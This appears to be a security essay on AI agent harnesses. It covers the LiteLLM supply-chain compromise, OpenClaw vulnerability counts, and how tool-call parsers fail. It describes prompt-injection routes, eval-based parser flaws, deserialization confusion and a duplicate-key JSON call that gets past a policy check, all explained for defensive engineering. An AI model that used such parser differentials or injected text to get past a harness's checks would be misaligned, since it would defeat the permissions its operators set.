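According to Barbaste and colleagues, the smallest harness in the study, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model one tool, a command line. It builds its prompt from a single template and reaches the model through a single call to LiteLLM, a Python library that offers one interface to many model providers.

Suppose a developer runs the harness on a laptop and has it execute the model's commands inside a Docker container. The harness holds a secret key for the model provider, and the container does not. The rule is that only the provider may receive the key. The trusted computing base for this rule has six layers.

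1. *The agent loop, about 100 lines.* It has to send every command to the container and never to the laptop's own command line.
2. *The rest of the repository, about 5,000 lines with the loop included.* This code reads the settings and starts the container, and a mistake could make the key visible inside it.
3. *LiteLLM.* It receives the key and attaches it to each request, so it must send the requests to the right address.
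4. *The template package, LiteLLM's own dependencies and whatever those import.* Most of them have no use for the key, but all of them can read it.
5. *The Python interpreter and its standard library.* They execute everything above.
6. *Docker and the laptop's kernel.* They keep the model's commands away from the harness's memory and files.

If these layers work, the key stays safe whatever command the model issues, even if the harness misreads it. This is a good design for such a small program, but a reviewer who reads the 100 lines checks only the first layer. Most of the code that could leak the key is in the other five.

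The third and fourth layers can also change without any edit to the harness. If the developer has not pinned the version of LiteLLM, a fresh installation tomorrow may contain different code from one made today.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. Four organizations' accounts give the following timeline.

- *19 March.* Attackers compromised Trivy, a program that developers use to scan software for vulnerabilities. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the later attacks to this campaign.
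- *24 March, 10:39 UTC.* Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 became available on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).
- *1 hour 19 minutes after the upload.* A user reported the malware. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 13 such reports in all.
- *2 hours 32 minutes after the upload.* PyPI quarantined the package, which stopped further downloads.
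- *24 March, 16:15 UTC.* A public vulnerability database issued its advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduced.
- *27 March.* Two malicious versions of telnyx, a package for telephone and messaging services, appeared on PyPI.
- *30 March.* LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt release system.

LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their automated release checks. They believe that the Trivy compromise exposed their PyPI publishing credentials, and that the attackers then uploaded the two versions directly. The malicious code was in the published packages but never in the public source repository, so even a line-by-line review of the repository would not have found it. Trivy never runs inside an agent, but the release process made it part of the trusted computing base for LiteLLM's users.

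The malware looked for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys developers use to log in to other machines, then sent what it found to the attackers. In version 1.82.7, it started when a program imported the affected part of the library. In the later version, installing the library was enough to start it (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). The attack involved no prompt injection or hijacked model. No defense that monitors tool calls could have stopped it, because the code was already running with the user's permissions.

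LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, well above the library's normal rate of roughly 1,700 a minute for all versions. The longer period fits the downloads better, and PyPI carried out the quarantine itself.

From the same numbers, PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations did not pin a version and so took the latest. Many of those users may never have chosen LiteLLM. Its developers warned that agent frameworks, tool servers and similar programs could have installed it as a transitive dependency. The recruiting company Mercor said it was "one of thousands" of victims. Snyk, which sells security software, relayed reports that the attackers used stolen credentials to reach Mercor's internal systems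 and take source code.

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because its build specifies an exact version of every dependency. PyPI recommends fixing versions with lock files, which also record a checksum of each package's contents. A list of version numbers alone is weaker because developers can't use it to detect changed contents. PyPI also suggests waiting before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have been enough to avoid the compromised releases of LiteLLM and telnyx, which PyPI quarantined within hours. Waiting also delays security fixes, so developers need a way to install urgent ones sooner.

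PyPI recommends that package publishers replace long-lived publishing keys with credentials that expire soon after use, and both projects have since done so. All of these measures make a malicious version less likely to reach an agent, but they don't limit what it can do once it is there. LiteLLM therefore remains in the trusted computing base of any harness that imports it.

### What a line count leaves out

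Some trusted code is missing from the harness's repository and dependency list because the harness downloads it later. Barbaste and colleagues describe several cases. Pi downloads the latest releases of two search programs if the computer lacks them. OpenCode can download about 25 language servers, which are programs that check code for errors. Codex can install the tool servers that a skill (a folder of instructions and scripts for the model) lists as requirements. These programs may run as separate processes, but unless restricted, they have the same user permissions as the harness.

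A project can also lower its count by moving code elsewhere. In spring 2026 OpenClaw turned its official connections to model providers and messaging services into separate packages. A user who installs only one or two of them trusts less code, since the others never enter the process, but a user who installs all of them trusts as much code as before, even though the main repository is smaller. NanoCo's figure of about 29,300 lines for NanoClaw similarly leaves out Docker and the separate credential store that NanoClaw's security depends on.

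Rewriting a dependency has a comparable effect. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* evaluates standard-library-only replacements, written with help from a language model, for popular Python packages. The replacements score zero on all four of the paper's supply-chain measures because those measures count only outside code. Removing outside code helps against an attack like the one on LiteLLM, but the replacement code still has to be correct, and it may have had far fewer users to find its mistakes.

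Settings can change what a harness does without adding to its line count. For example, OpenAI's servers send Codex a catalog that determines the prompt and the kinds of tools each model receives, and OpenAI can update the catalog without releasing a new version of Codex. Package graphs also omit some lower-level dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus note that their graph shows only what package managers can resolve, so it leaves out a program's reliance on the Linux kernel or a graphics driver.

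Lines also differ in how much damage a mistake in them can do. A hundred lines that run commands with the user's full permissions deserve more attention than 10,000 lines that draw a settings page in a separate process. The programming language matters too, because ordinary Rust rules out many memory errors that C allows. A compact line of Python may also hide more behavior than five plain ones.

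Finally, a line count doesn't show who can change the code. The number of publishing accounts, which *Stdlib or Third-Party?* lists last in its measurement method, is a better indicator. A harness that imports 30 tiny packages from 30 different people may gain only a few thousand lines, but an attacker needs to take over only one of the 30 accounts. Even the number of accounts is too low a count for a case like LiteLLM, where the attack began with a tool that the package's developers used but its users never installed.

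## How often harnesses and frameworks have failed

The size of a harness indicates how many mistakes it might contain, and public vulnerability records show some of the mistakes people have found. Projects disclose security flaws mainly through CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalog covering all kinds of software, and advisories, which are notices they publish about their own code, often on GitHub. An advisory may not have a CVE number, so the two totals for the same program can differ widely.

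### Counting OpenClaw's flaws

OpenClaw, the personal assistant first released in November 2025, has the longest record. Pirch and colleagues found over 100 CVEs for it on a public list on 27 April 2026, including 5 critical and 41 of high severity. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed by the end of the month, while developers were still merging fixes for the first group, and 247 more by mid-April.

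The latest total with a clear cut-off date is 602 advisories by 15 May, or nearly six a day since the end of January. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained this total directly from GitHub for *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*.

Commercial trackers' counts differ from these figures and from each other. Radical Notion's undated page *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* lists 401 CVEs, while WatchStack's *openclaw* page lists 992, the latest from 16 June. At the spring's pace, OpenClaw would have had fewer than 800 advisories by that date, so WatchStack's total probably includes duplicates or records that others would exclude. Corgea, which sells dependency scanning, labels some OpenClaw entries in its own list as duplicate advisories. *ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies agents, attributes the larger vendor totals to different rules for aggregating records.

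CVE numbers can also lag far behind advisories. AKAOMA's *openclaw CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) listed only five CVEs on 15 February, but the audit had produced 73 advisories by the next day. Some of the numbers came later through VulnCheck, an outside firm. VulnCheck updated one of its OpenClaw records in the public database GCVE (2026) on 5 March, 19 seconds after another GCVE record, which suggests it was processing a batch. *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), an automated dashboard, has a separate category for advisories awaiting a CVE.

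Most of the flaws are not severe. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* matched 446 of the 602 advisories to vulnerable source code, and 146 of those (33%) were high or critical. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) puts the share at about 50% among 13,199 GitHub advisories for software in general, mostly from 2026. OpenClaw's share could be lower because the project publishes more of its minor flaws, not because its code is safer. Neither Radical Notion nor WatchStack found an OpenClaw flaw in the US government's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, but this is weak evidence of safety because the catalog includes only confirmed cases.

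### Flaws per thousand lines

OpenClaw's number of CVEs per thousand lines of code varies widely depending on which totals are used, so this measure is an unreliable way to compare it with a smaller program. With 100 CVEs and the 434,453 lines that NanoCo counted, the rate is 100 ÷ 434.453, or about 0.23 CVEs per thousand lines.

| OpenClaw total | Source | Flaws per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
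| 5 CVEs (15 February) | AKAOMA | 0.01 |
| 100 CVEs (27 April) | Pirch and colleagues | 0.23 |
| 401 CVEs (undated) | Radical Notion | 0.92 |
| 602 advisories (15 May) | *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* | 1.39 |
| 992 CVEs (latest from 16 June) | WatchStack | 2.28 |

The highest figure is about 200 times the lowest. Part of the rise is real, because researchers kept finding flaws. But the mid-April count of 470 advisories is more than four times the late-April count of about 100 CVEs, even though the two dates are close.

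The measure is even less useful for ranking products. A 5,000-line harness with no CVEs has a density of zero, and a single CVE would raise it to 0.2, close to OpenClaw's 0.23. The zero might mean that the code is good or that nobody has looked for vulnerabilities.

Many people have examined OpenClaw. It gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its January relaunch, and Suwansathit and colleagues note that this made it an unusually visible target before it had a mature process for handling reports. Its advisories tripled in the last 12 days of February, probably because of closer scrutiny, since the code is unlikely to have become three times worse in that time. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, found that disclosed vulnerabilities in all software more than doubled in 2026, after AI agents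 had become able to find flaws in real programs without human help. A harness that became popular in 2026 has therefore probably faced a more thorough search than one that was popular in 2024.

Disclosure habits distort the comparison in the other direction. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) had to search ordinary GitHub issues as well as vulnerability databases for *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, because developers fix some flaws without disclosing them. A secretive project will therefore look safer than an open one with identical code, as will a vendor that is slow to request CVE numbers, at least until they are issued.

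Projects also differ in how they divide flaws into reports. Suwansathit and colleagues trace OpenClaw's 77 advisories about command approval to the single design assumption that a harness can tell what a command will do by analyzing its text. These advisories could be counted as 77 flaws or as one design error.

The results of a simple database search can be misleading. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the CVE database for "Model Context Protocol" and "MCP" and found 119 records. Removing duplicates and withdrawn entries left 108, of which 72 used "MCP" for something else, such as a chip component. Only 24 records passed all their checks. Fourteen of those appear to date from January 2025 only because the dataset assigns 1 January to any record that gives just a year, so a chart by month would show a false spike in disclosures.

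Automated scanners do not solve these problems. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* tested two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on the vulnerable code behind 217 OpenClaw advisories. Together they caught 31%, even though any warning in a file that the fix later changed counted as a success. With rules written specially for agents, Semgrep caught 67% and CodeQL 75%. However, when the improved scanners were run on OpenClaw's code as of June 2026, 44 of 50 sampled warnings were false alarms. A fairer comparison of two harnesses would have the same reviewers spend equal time on each and use a single definition of a flaw.

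### Security flaws and ordinary bugs

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 classify faults instead of only counting them. Three cover all kinds of defects. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) is based on users' bug reports for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examines bugs that had been fixed in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) studies the programs that developers build with such frameworks. Shen and colleagues cover only vulnerabilities, as does *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026).

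| Study | Sample | Main categories |
|---|---|---|
| *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* | 3,864 closed bug reports | Integration errors 21%, configuration and setup 16%, model behavior 10% |
| Zhang, Zhang and Tan | 409 fixed framework bugs | General programming faults 52%, agent-specific faults 22%, documentation 12% |
| Islam and colleagues | 1,268 posts and code snippets | Eleven bug types, including faulty prompts and faulty parsing of model output |
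| Shen and colleagues | 221 vulnerabilities in 50 applications | Code injection 48, path traversal 39, authentication and authorization 35 |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 AI components | 116 related to language models, of which 41 need a model's involvement |

Path traversal means getting a program to open a file outside its permitted folder. The usual fix is to find the file's real location and then check that it is inside that folder.

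Only 66 of the 3,864 bug reports for the three coding tools (1.7%) described security bugs. This is a poor estimate of how many defects affect security, because users report what interrupts their work, and people who find a vulnerability often tell the developer privately. The researchers also attributed 160 reports to problems with permissions and security, but in 85 of those the tool had too few privileges to finish a task, which is inconvenient but seldom dangerous.

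An ordinary bug can also become a security flaw when a policy depends on the faulty code. Zhang, Zhang and Tan found 14 bugs in which a framework silently ignored a user's setting. In one, a user requested four graphics processors, but the work ran on the main processor. That only slowed the work, but if a harness ignored a list of permitted folders in the same way, the agent could read files its owner meant to protect. The sample also includes 17 missing checks and 10 cases in which a framework failed to pass on an optional parameter. A dropped parameter rarely produces an error message, so a user may never learn that a restriction was not in force.

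Many fixes also lack a test that would catch the same bug if it returned. Excluding documentation, about half of the fixes that Zhang, Zhang and Tan studied included tests. The code that connects a framework to models had the most bugs, 101 of the 409, but only 47% of its fixes included tests, compared with 66% for the code that coordinates agents and tasks.

There is less evidence on how quickly developers fix these faults. Shen and colleagues class a fix within 60 days as high priority and a later one as low priority. They chose this threshold from their own experience because the field has no accepted standard. For OpenClaw, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw for 130 of the 602 advisories, which makes more than a fifth of the repairs hard to date. The framework study includes only bugs that developers fixed, so it can't show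 how many they left unfixed. Across all software, Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix in 2026, despite the surge in disclosures. This suggests that developers in general have kept up so far, but it is weak evidence about agent developers.

### Old mistakes and new input

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* describes the flaws in an agent's code as "ordinary software faults" with unusual authority behind them, and OpenClaw's record largely supports this. Among its 446 advisories, the most common class is incorrect authorization, with 77 cases, followed by path traversal with 31 and command injection with 30. The earlier 470 advisories, sorted by component, show a similar pattern. Just over half concern either the gateway, a central server that authenticates connections, or the adapters for messaging services, while only 11 concern the text that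 the model reads. He and colleagues found that poor input checking, another old mistake, was involved in 18 of their 24 MCP vulnerabilities.

Ma and colleagues asked more precisely whether exploiting each flaw requires a language model to do something. Five researchers read the records and found that it does for 41 of the 2,888, or 1.4%. That share is misleadingly small for agents, because most of the other vulnerabilities are in software for tasks such as deep learning and have no connection with language models. Among the 116 vulnerabilities connected with language models, the share is 35%. The root causes that Shen and colleagues list for agent applications imply a similar figure. In 52 of their 221 cases, an application passed the model's output to a tool without proper filtering. Another 11 involved parsing the output, failing to handle an error during generation, or running a model-written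 script in a browser. Together, these are 29% of the cases.

The 41 cases are also unusually severe, with 21 rated critical. That share is higher than among conventional vulnerabilities, by 30 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 35 according to its results section. The cases are probably so severe because 20 of the flaws let a program execute code or expressions that the model wrote, so an attacker who controls the model can run almost anything.

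Most of these cases repeat an old mistake with a new source of input. Besides the 20 code-execution flaws, 7 involve database queries written by the model and 4 involve unsafe display of its output. Programmers have long known not to pass a stranger's text unchecked to an interpreter, a database or a web page, but these developers apparently treated the model's text as part of their own program. The usual repair is to make the text safe at the point of use. Ma and colleagues found that AI repair agents often filtered the wording of the model's output instead, which blocked some attacks but left other routes to the same operation. In one display flaw, the project's own developers restored the step that cleans text immediately before display, so it covered every message.

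Some faults arise only because a program works with a model. Of the 88 agent-specific bugs in the framework study, 48 came from mismatches with models or the services that supply them. For example, one model sent a tool call in several pieces and left the tool's name out of the later ones, and LangChain failed to join them. Another 24 bugs gave the model a faulty prompt, the wrong conversation history or stale information about its task. Developers can repair such bugs with ordinary code, but they need to know how each model behaves, and a new model may behave differently.

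Ma and colleagues found seven cases in which the model chose a privileged action or supplied its arguments. These are the hardest cases for conventional input checks because such a call can be well formed and still do what an attacker wants. The harness therefore needs a rule about whether the agent may take that action, as well as a format check.

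## Parsers that turn model output into actions

A parser turns a language model's text into the definite values a tool needs, such as a file name or a number. A misread call alone gives a hijacked model no advantage, because the model could have requested the same call directly. The parser must still be trusted for two reasons. Some parsers act on the text while reading it, for example by running part of it as a program. And if a second component parses the same text again, it may produce a different call from the one the policy code approved.

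### From tokens to a call

Suppose an agent has a tool called `read_file`, which takes a path and a maximum number of lines, and a user asks for the first 20 lines of `notes/today.txt`. The model's reply becomes an action in six steps, and an attacker who controls the model chooses the input to each step.

1. *The chat template.* A model works on tokens, which are numbers that stand for short pieces of text. The chat template joins the messages and tool descriptions into one sequence and puts special markers between them, and the model learns to put similar markers around a tool call. If a stranger's email contains the characters of a marker and the software encodes them as a real one, the email can pass for a message from the user. That breaks any rule that depends on who wrote what, so the software must encode outside text as ordinary characters only.
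2. *Extraction.* Code searches the reply for the markers and cuts out the text between them. A loose search can mistake a quotation for a call, so even a well-behaved model could trigger an action by quoting a web page.
3. *Syntax.* A parser turns the extracted text, usually JSON or an XML-like notation, into a tree of names and values. Repeated names, enormous numbers and thousands of nested brackets all arrive here.
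4. *Schema validation.* Code compares the tree with the tool's declared arguments. Anything it wrongly lets through reaches a tool whose developer assumed it could not happen.
5. *Type conversion.* XML-like notations deliver every value as text, so code has to turn the characters "20" into the number 20. The danger is in guessing the type of a value that an attacker wrote.
6. *Reconstruction.* The last step builds whatever the tool needs, such as a function call, a database query, a command line or an object belonging to a framework. A mistake here can turn data into instructions.

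Several of these steps often run outside the harness. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, includes separate tool-call parsers for different model families. A flaw in one of these parsers exposes the machine that runs the model, which may also serve other users.

The notation also varies widely between harnesses. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 typed tools in Claude Code and 13 file-editing formats in Aider. Codex can run the model's tool calls as JavaScript, and mini-SWE-agent accepts any shell command. A parser can determine everything relevant about a `read_file` call with two arguments, but very little about what an arbitrary program will do.

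### Language-theoretic security

The theory behind that difference is language-theoretic security, or LangSec, which is older than agents. In 2011, *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, proposed treating a program's valid inputs as a formal language and its input-handling code as a recognizer for that language. A recognizer accepts every valid input and rejects everything else. An exploit, in this view, is an input that makes the program perform a computation its designers did not expect.

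Formal languages are ranked by the machine needed to recognize them. A fixed-length code needs only a finite number of states. Nested structures such as JSON also need a stack to remember which brackets are open. At the top are inputs that are programs in a general-purpose language, and no algorithm can decide in general what such a program will do. Sassaman and colleagues therefore treat computing power as a privilege that designers should grant as sparingly as access to files. They describe JSON as close to what they recommend for exchanging nested data.

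Their second principle is that whenever one component turns data into text and another turns it back, security depends on the two performing equivalent computations. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars describe the same language if they are deterministic context-free, a simpler class of nested languages, but no algorithm can do this for context-free languages in general.

*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, a 2016 paper by Momot, Bratus and two colleagues, turned the theory into rules for programmers. Under these rules, a developer should define the acceptable input exactly, keep that definition as simple as possible, and recognize the whole input before acting on any of it. The opposite habit is "shotgun parsing", in which a program scatters its checks through the code that processes the input. By the time a late check fails, the program has already acted on part of an invalid input.

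For `read_file`, an exact definition might require an object with one `path`, a string of at most 200 characters, and one `max_lines`, a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The recognizer rejects a third argument, a repeated argument, the string "20" in place of the number 20, and anything after the closing bracket. A developer can write this recognizer in a page of code and test it thoroughly.

To estimate the rules' value, the researchers reviewed 47 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL, a cryptography library, had disclosed between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that 35 of them (74.5%) would not have occurred in a library that followed the rules. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. The percentage should not be applied to agents, because the researchers were judging rules they themselves promote and OpenSSL is a C library that handles complicated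 binary formats. The review does show that input handling can be the weakest part even of a program whose main difficulty seems to lie elsewhere. Sassaman and colleagues also say that a correct parser reduces what an attacker can reach but does not make the system unexploitable.

### A call with two paths

Two parsers can accept exactly the same texts and still extract different values from them. In LangSec this is a parser differential. JSON has a well-known one, because an object can contain the same name twice:

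```
{"path": "notes/today.txt", "path": "notes/draft.txt", "max_lines": 20}
```

Suppose the agent may read today's notes but not the draft. The policy code's parser keeps the first value, `notes/today.txt`, so the policy code approves the call. The tool then receives the original text, but its parser keeps the last value, so it opens the draft. This breaks the rule even though both programs work as their developers intended.

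Neither parser violates the standard. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) says that names within an object "SHOULD be unique", which is a recommendation. According to Bray, software handles repeated names unpredictably. Many programs report only the last value, others report an error, and some report every value. A parallel specification, ECMA-404, does not require unique names. In October 2025, a reader reported the difference between the two specifications as a contradiction, and the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) lists the report as rejected. While the 2017 text was still a draft, a security reviewer for the IETF, which publishes the standard, warned that keeping only the first or last duplicate could let an attacker bypass security checks.

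The repair is to parse once and pass on the typed value:

1. Parse the model's text with a parser that rejects repeated names.
2. Convert the result into a typed record with exactly one path and one line count.
3. Give that record to the policy code, and give the same record to the tool.
4. If the tool runs in another process, write new JSON from the record. Never forward the original text.

The third step would close the gap even if the parser accepted duplicates, because the policy code and the tool would share one interpretation. Rejecting duplicates is still worthwhile because an approval screen or log may display the original text.

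A signature or digest of the text does not help when two programs interpret the same bytes differently. Momot and colleagues describe an example, the Android Master Key flaws. Android checked an app's signature with a Java program and installed the app with a C++ program. The two interpreted the package differently, so an attacker could install contents that the signature check had not covered. The fix eventually included using the same parser for both jobs.

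Differentials of this kind are common. In *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers*, Möller, Weißberg and colleagues (2024) ran 22 popular parsers against each other for 24 hours, using only valid JSON, and found 29,266 inputs that they handled differently. Only two groups of parsers agreed completely among themselves, one of eight and one of two. Parsers written for the same programming language were no more likely to agree. One Java parser, gson, removes any argument whose value is null, which could lead later code to substitute an unsafe default. Parsers also treat large numbers differently, so 12345678901234567 may stay exact, lose its last digits or become 4294967296. Under Bray's standard, parsers can be expected to agree only on whole numbers up to 2⁵³ − 1, or about nine quadrillion, so a tool should take long account numbers as strings.

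In *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, Kivalo and Ginzboorg (2026) tested 41 parsers from ten languages and two database engines on inputs that included malformed text. They found potentially exploitable discrepancies in 59.7% of parser pairs, though whether a discrepancy can be exploited depends on the application. They also audited about 20 open-source projects and found three ways to bypass input validation, one of them in a server's schema check. They also cite a 2017 flaw in the database CouchDB, which arose because two of its parsers handled duplicate names differently.

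A harness written in a single language may use one JSON parser throughout, but the risk of parsers disagreeing grows when it passes calls to tools written in other languages. Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025) reports that Go's original JSON parser keeps the last value when a name is duplicated and ignores capitalization in names. Its successor does neither, so even upgrading a tool can change how it interprets a call.

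The operating system interprets a file path again when it opens the file, so parsing the JSON does not determine which file the path refers to. A shell command goes through a far more complicated interpreter, which is why permission checks on commands are so difficult.

### Parsers that ran what the model wrote

The most dangerous parsers treat the model's text as a program. LangChain's early math component, LLMMathChain, asked a model to translate a word problem into Python and then ran the result, so prompt injection could execute arbitrary code (CVE-2023-29374). LangChain's developers switched to numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions, but numexpr itself used Python's evaluator and needed its own fix before it was reasonably safe with hostile text. The fix for this class of parser is a small evaluator that accepts only numbers, operators and a fixed list of functions.

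LangChain was not unusual. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 frameworks.

vLLM repeated the mistake in 2025, in a less obvious place. Its parser for Qwen3-Coder, a coding model whose tool calls use an XML-like notation, had to convert each argument from text to the right type. The vulnerability database Miggo's *CVE-2025-9141* entry describes the sequence. The code handled standard types first, then tried to decode the value as JSON, and if that failed it passed the value to `eval()`, the Python function that runs text as code. An attacker who could get the model to write a suitable argument could therefore run code on the server.

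The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), lists three conditions: the operator has turned on automatic tool calling, the operator has selected this parser, and the tool's description does not give the argument a recognized type. The flaw affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 and scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, the parser entered vLLM in July 2025, and the flaw was disclosed and patched on 20 August.

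No policy check in the harness could have stopped this attack, because the code ran on the inference server before the harness received the call. Because of the third condition, the dangerous line never ran if the tool description gave every argument a definite type. Bray's standard had warned against parsing JSON with `eval()`-like functions in any language, because the text could contain executable code. The safe fix is to accept only literal values, such as numbers, strings and lists, and otherwise leave the argument as text or reject the call.

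### Parsers that rebuilt objects

CVE-2025-68664 is a flaw in how LangChain serializes objects. Serialization turns an object in a program's memory into text for storage or transmission, and deserialization rebuilds the object. LangChain marks its own serialized objects with a reserved name. Its serialization functions did not escape ordinary data that contained this name, so the loading functions later mistook the data for a LangChain object. This confusion between data and control did not involve running the model's text directly. An email that imitates a chat template's markers exploits the same confusion.

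The maintainers' advisory, carried in GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), rates the flaw critical. By default, the loader could fill in secrets from environment variables, so an attacker could extract passwords and keys. An attacker could also make the loader create objects with chosen settings, though an existing check limited these to classes from LangChain's own packages. Creating some of these objects contacts the network or accesses files.

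The most common route was through additional fields in the model's response, which prompt injection can influence and which LangChain serialized and reloaded while streaming. An application could be vulnerable even if it loaded only text it had written itself, because that text, which developers tend to regard as safe, may contain content from an untrusted source.

LangChain fixed the escaping in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81. It also restricted the loader to a list of permitted classes, turned off secret loading by default and blocked a kind of template that can execute code. The JavaScript edition had the same escaping bug. Its patch, described in Docker's *CVE-2025-68665* entry, also limits how deeply objects can nest, to prevent an attacker from exhausting the program's resources.

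Less than five months later, in May 2026, LangChain published a second advisory, CVE-2026-44843. Older parts of the framework were still calling the loader with a list that permitted every serializable LangChain class, and a related bug let some hostile data bypass the new escaping. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) describes one realistic attack, in which an attacker plants false messages in an agent's stored conversation history to influence later turns. LangChain tightened the loader again and began retiring the older interfaces.

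The second advisory tells developers not to use the loader as a general parser for request bodies, tool inputs or chat messages. It adds that applications are unlikely to be exposed if they first reduce incoming data to a fixed schema, such as a plain string. This puts LangSec's advice into practice. A tool call needs only a few strings and numbers, while a general loader accepts a description of almost any object in the framework. Escaping and lists of permitted classes make the loader safer, but an application that accepts only those simple values doesn't need the loader at all.

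### Malformed calls and lenient parsing

Models sometimes produce malformed calls. They add an explanation before the opening bracket, omit the closing one, or write a number as text. Mismatches with models or their providers caused more than half of the agent-specific framework bugs described earlier. A harness that rejects malformed calls looks unreliable to its users, so its developers have a strong incentive to guess the intended call instead.

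Internet engineers faced the same incentive. Under Postel's robustness principle, from the early standards, programs should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This helped programs from different developers work together, but Sassaman and colleagues argue that it made parsing less consistent. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (2012), Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus later attributed much of the problem to misinterpretations of the principle. The JSON standard still follows it, requiring programs that write JSON to conform strictly but allowing parsers to accept other forms. Möller and colleagues found seven parsers that accept raw control characters in strings, which the grammar forbids.

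vLLM's type conversion shows where leniency can lead. Each fallback rescued some calls that the previous attempt could not handle, and the last one ran code. Lenient extraction has also caused trouble. Another vLLM parser, for calls that look like Python, searched for them with a complicated nested pattern, which GitLab (2025) lists as a way to slow or stop the service. The time for some inputs grew exponentially with their length. A fix reduced the growth to the square of the length, but the advisory text in Corgea's *CVE-2025-48887* entry warns that the pattern may still cause problems. For an input of length 30, the improvement is from about a billion steps to 900. For 100,000 characters, the square is still ten billion.

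Momot and colleagues recommend that the parser reject invalid input outright, rather than close missing brackets or discard the invalid part. Agents can follow this advice more easily than most network programs, because the harness can return a precise error and let the model try again. A retry requires another model call and adds some delay, but it gives a hijacked model no advantage as long as every attempt goes through the same parser and policy check.

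Some harnesses will still need to tolerate a particular model's recurring format errors. Momot and colleagues suggest writing the tolerated form into the definition of valid input, so that reviewers can see exactly what the program accepts. The harness should then make any correction before the policy check and pass on only the corrected value. A correction made after the check, or separately in the harness and the tool, creates a new parser differential.

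### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls by limiting which tokens can come next as the model generates them. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A grammar engine tracks the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call. The inference server sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the rest, and picks one.

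If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, the new probability of an allowed token is *p*(*t*) divided by the sum of *p*(*u*) over all *u* in *A*. Suppose the model has written `"max_lines":` and the schema requires a whole number. With four candidate tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
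|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.82 |
| Quotation mark | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| all | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.18 |

In a real system, the calculation covers a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 tokens, and the engine repeats it for each new token. One token may also contain several characters, such as a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next name, so the engine must check that the grammar permits the whole sequence. A flat format needs only a finite set of states, but nested JSON also needs a stack, as in the LangSec hierarchy.

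If the engine is correct and generation runs to completion, the output fits the grammar. A length limit can still cut a call off in the middle. The grammar may also be looser than the developer thinks, because some engines support only part of the schema language, and one that silently ignores an unsupported rule will permit outputs that break it. If the grammar allows only tool calls, masking forces the model to produce a call even when it would otherwise have produced a refusal or a question.

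A well-formed call is not necessarily safe. The paths `notes/draft.txt` and `notes/today.txt` are equally valid strings. Constrained decoding would not have prevented the vLLM attack either, since a grammar that allows any string also allows a string of Python code. Constrained decoding can rule out the duplicate `path` if the grammar lists each argument once in a fixed order. A developer could also make the grammar accept only the permitted file names, but then the grammar would be policy code, and the engine would be trusted to enforce it.

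Relying on the grammar in this way puts the whole inference server in the trusted computing base, along with any router between it and the harness that could substitute another reply. The harness can avoid this by validating every reply with its own strict parser. It then relies on the grammar engine only to reduce the number of failed attempts, and a fault in the engine cannot get an invalid call past the harness.

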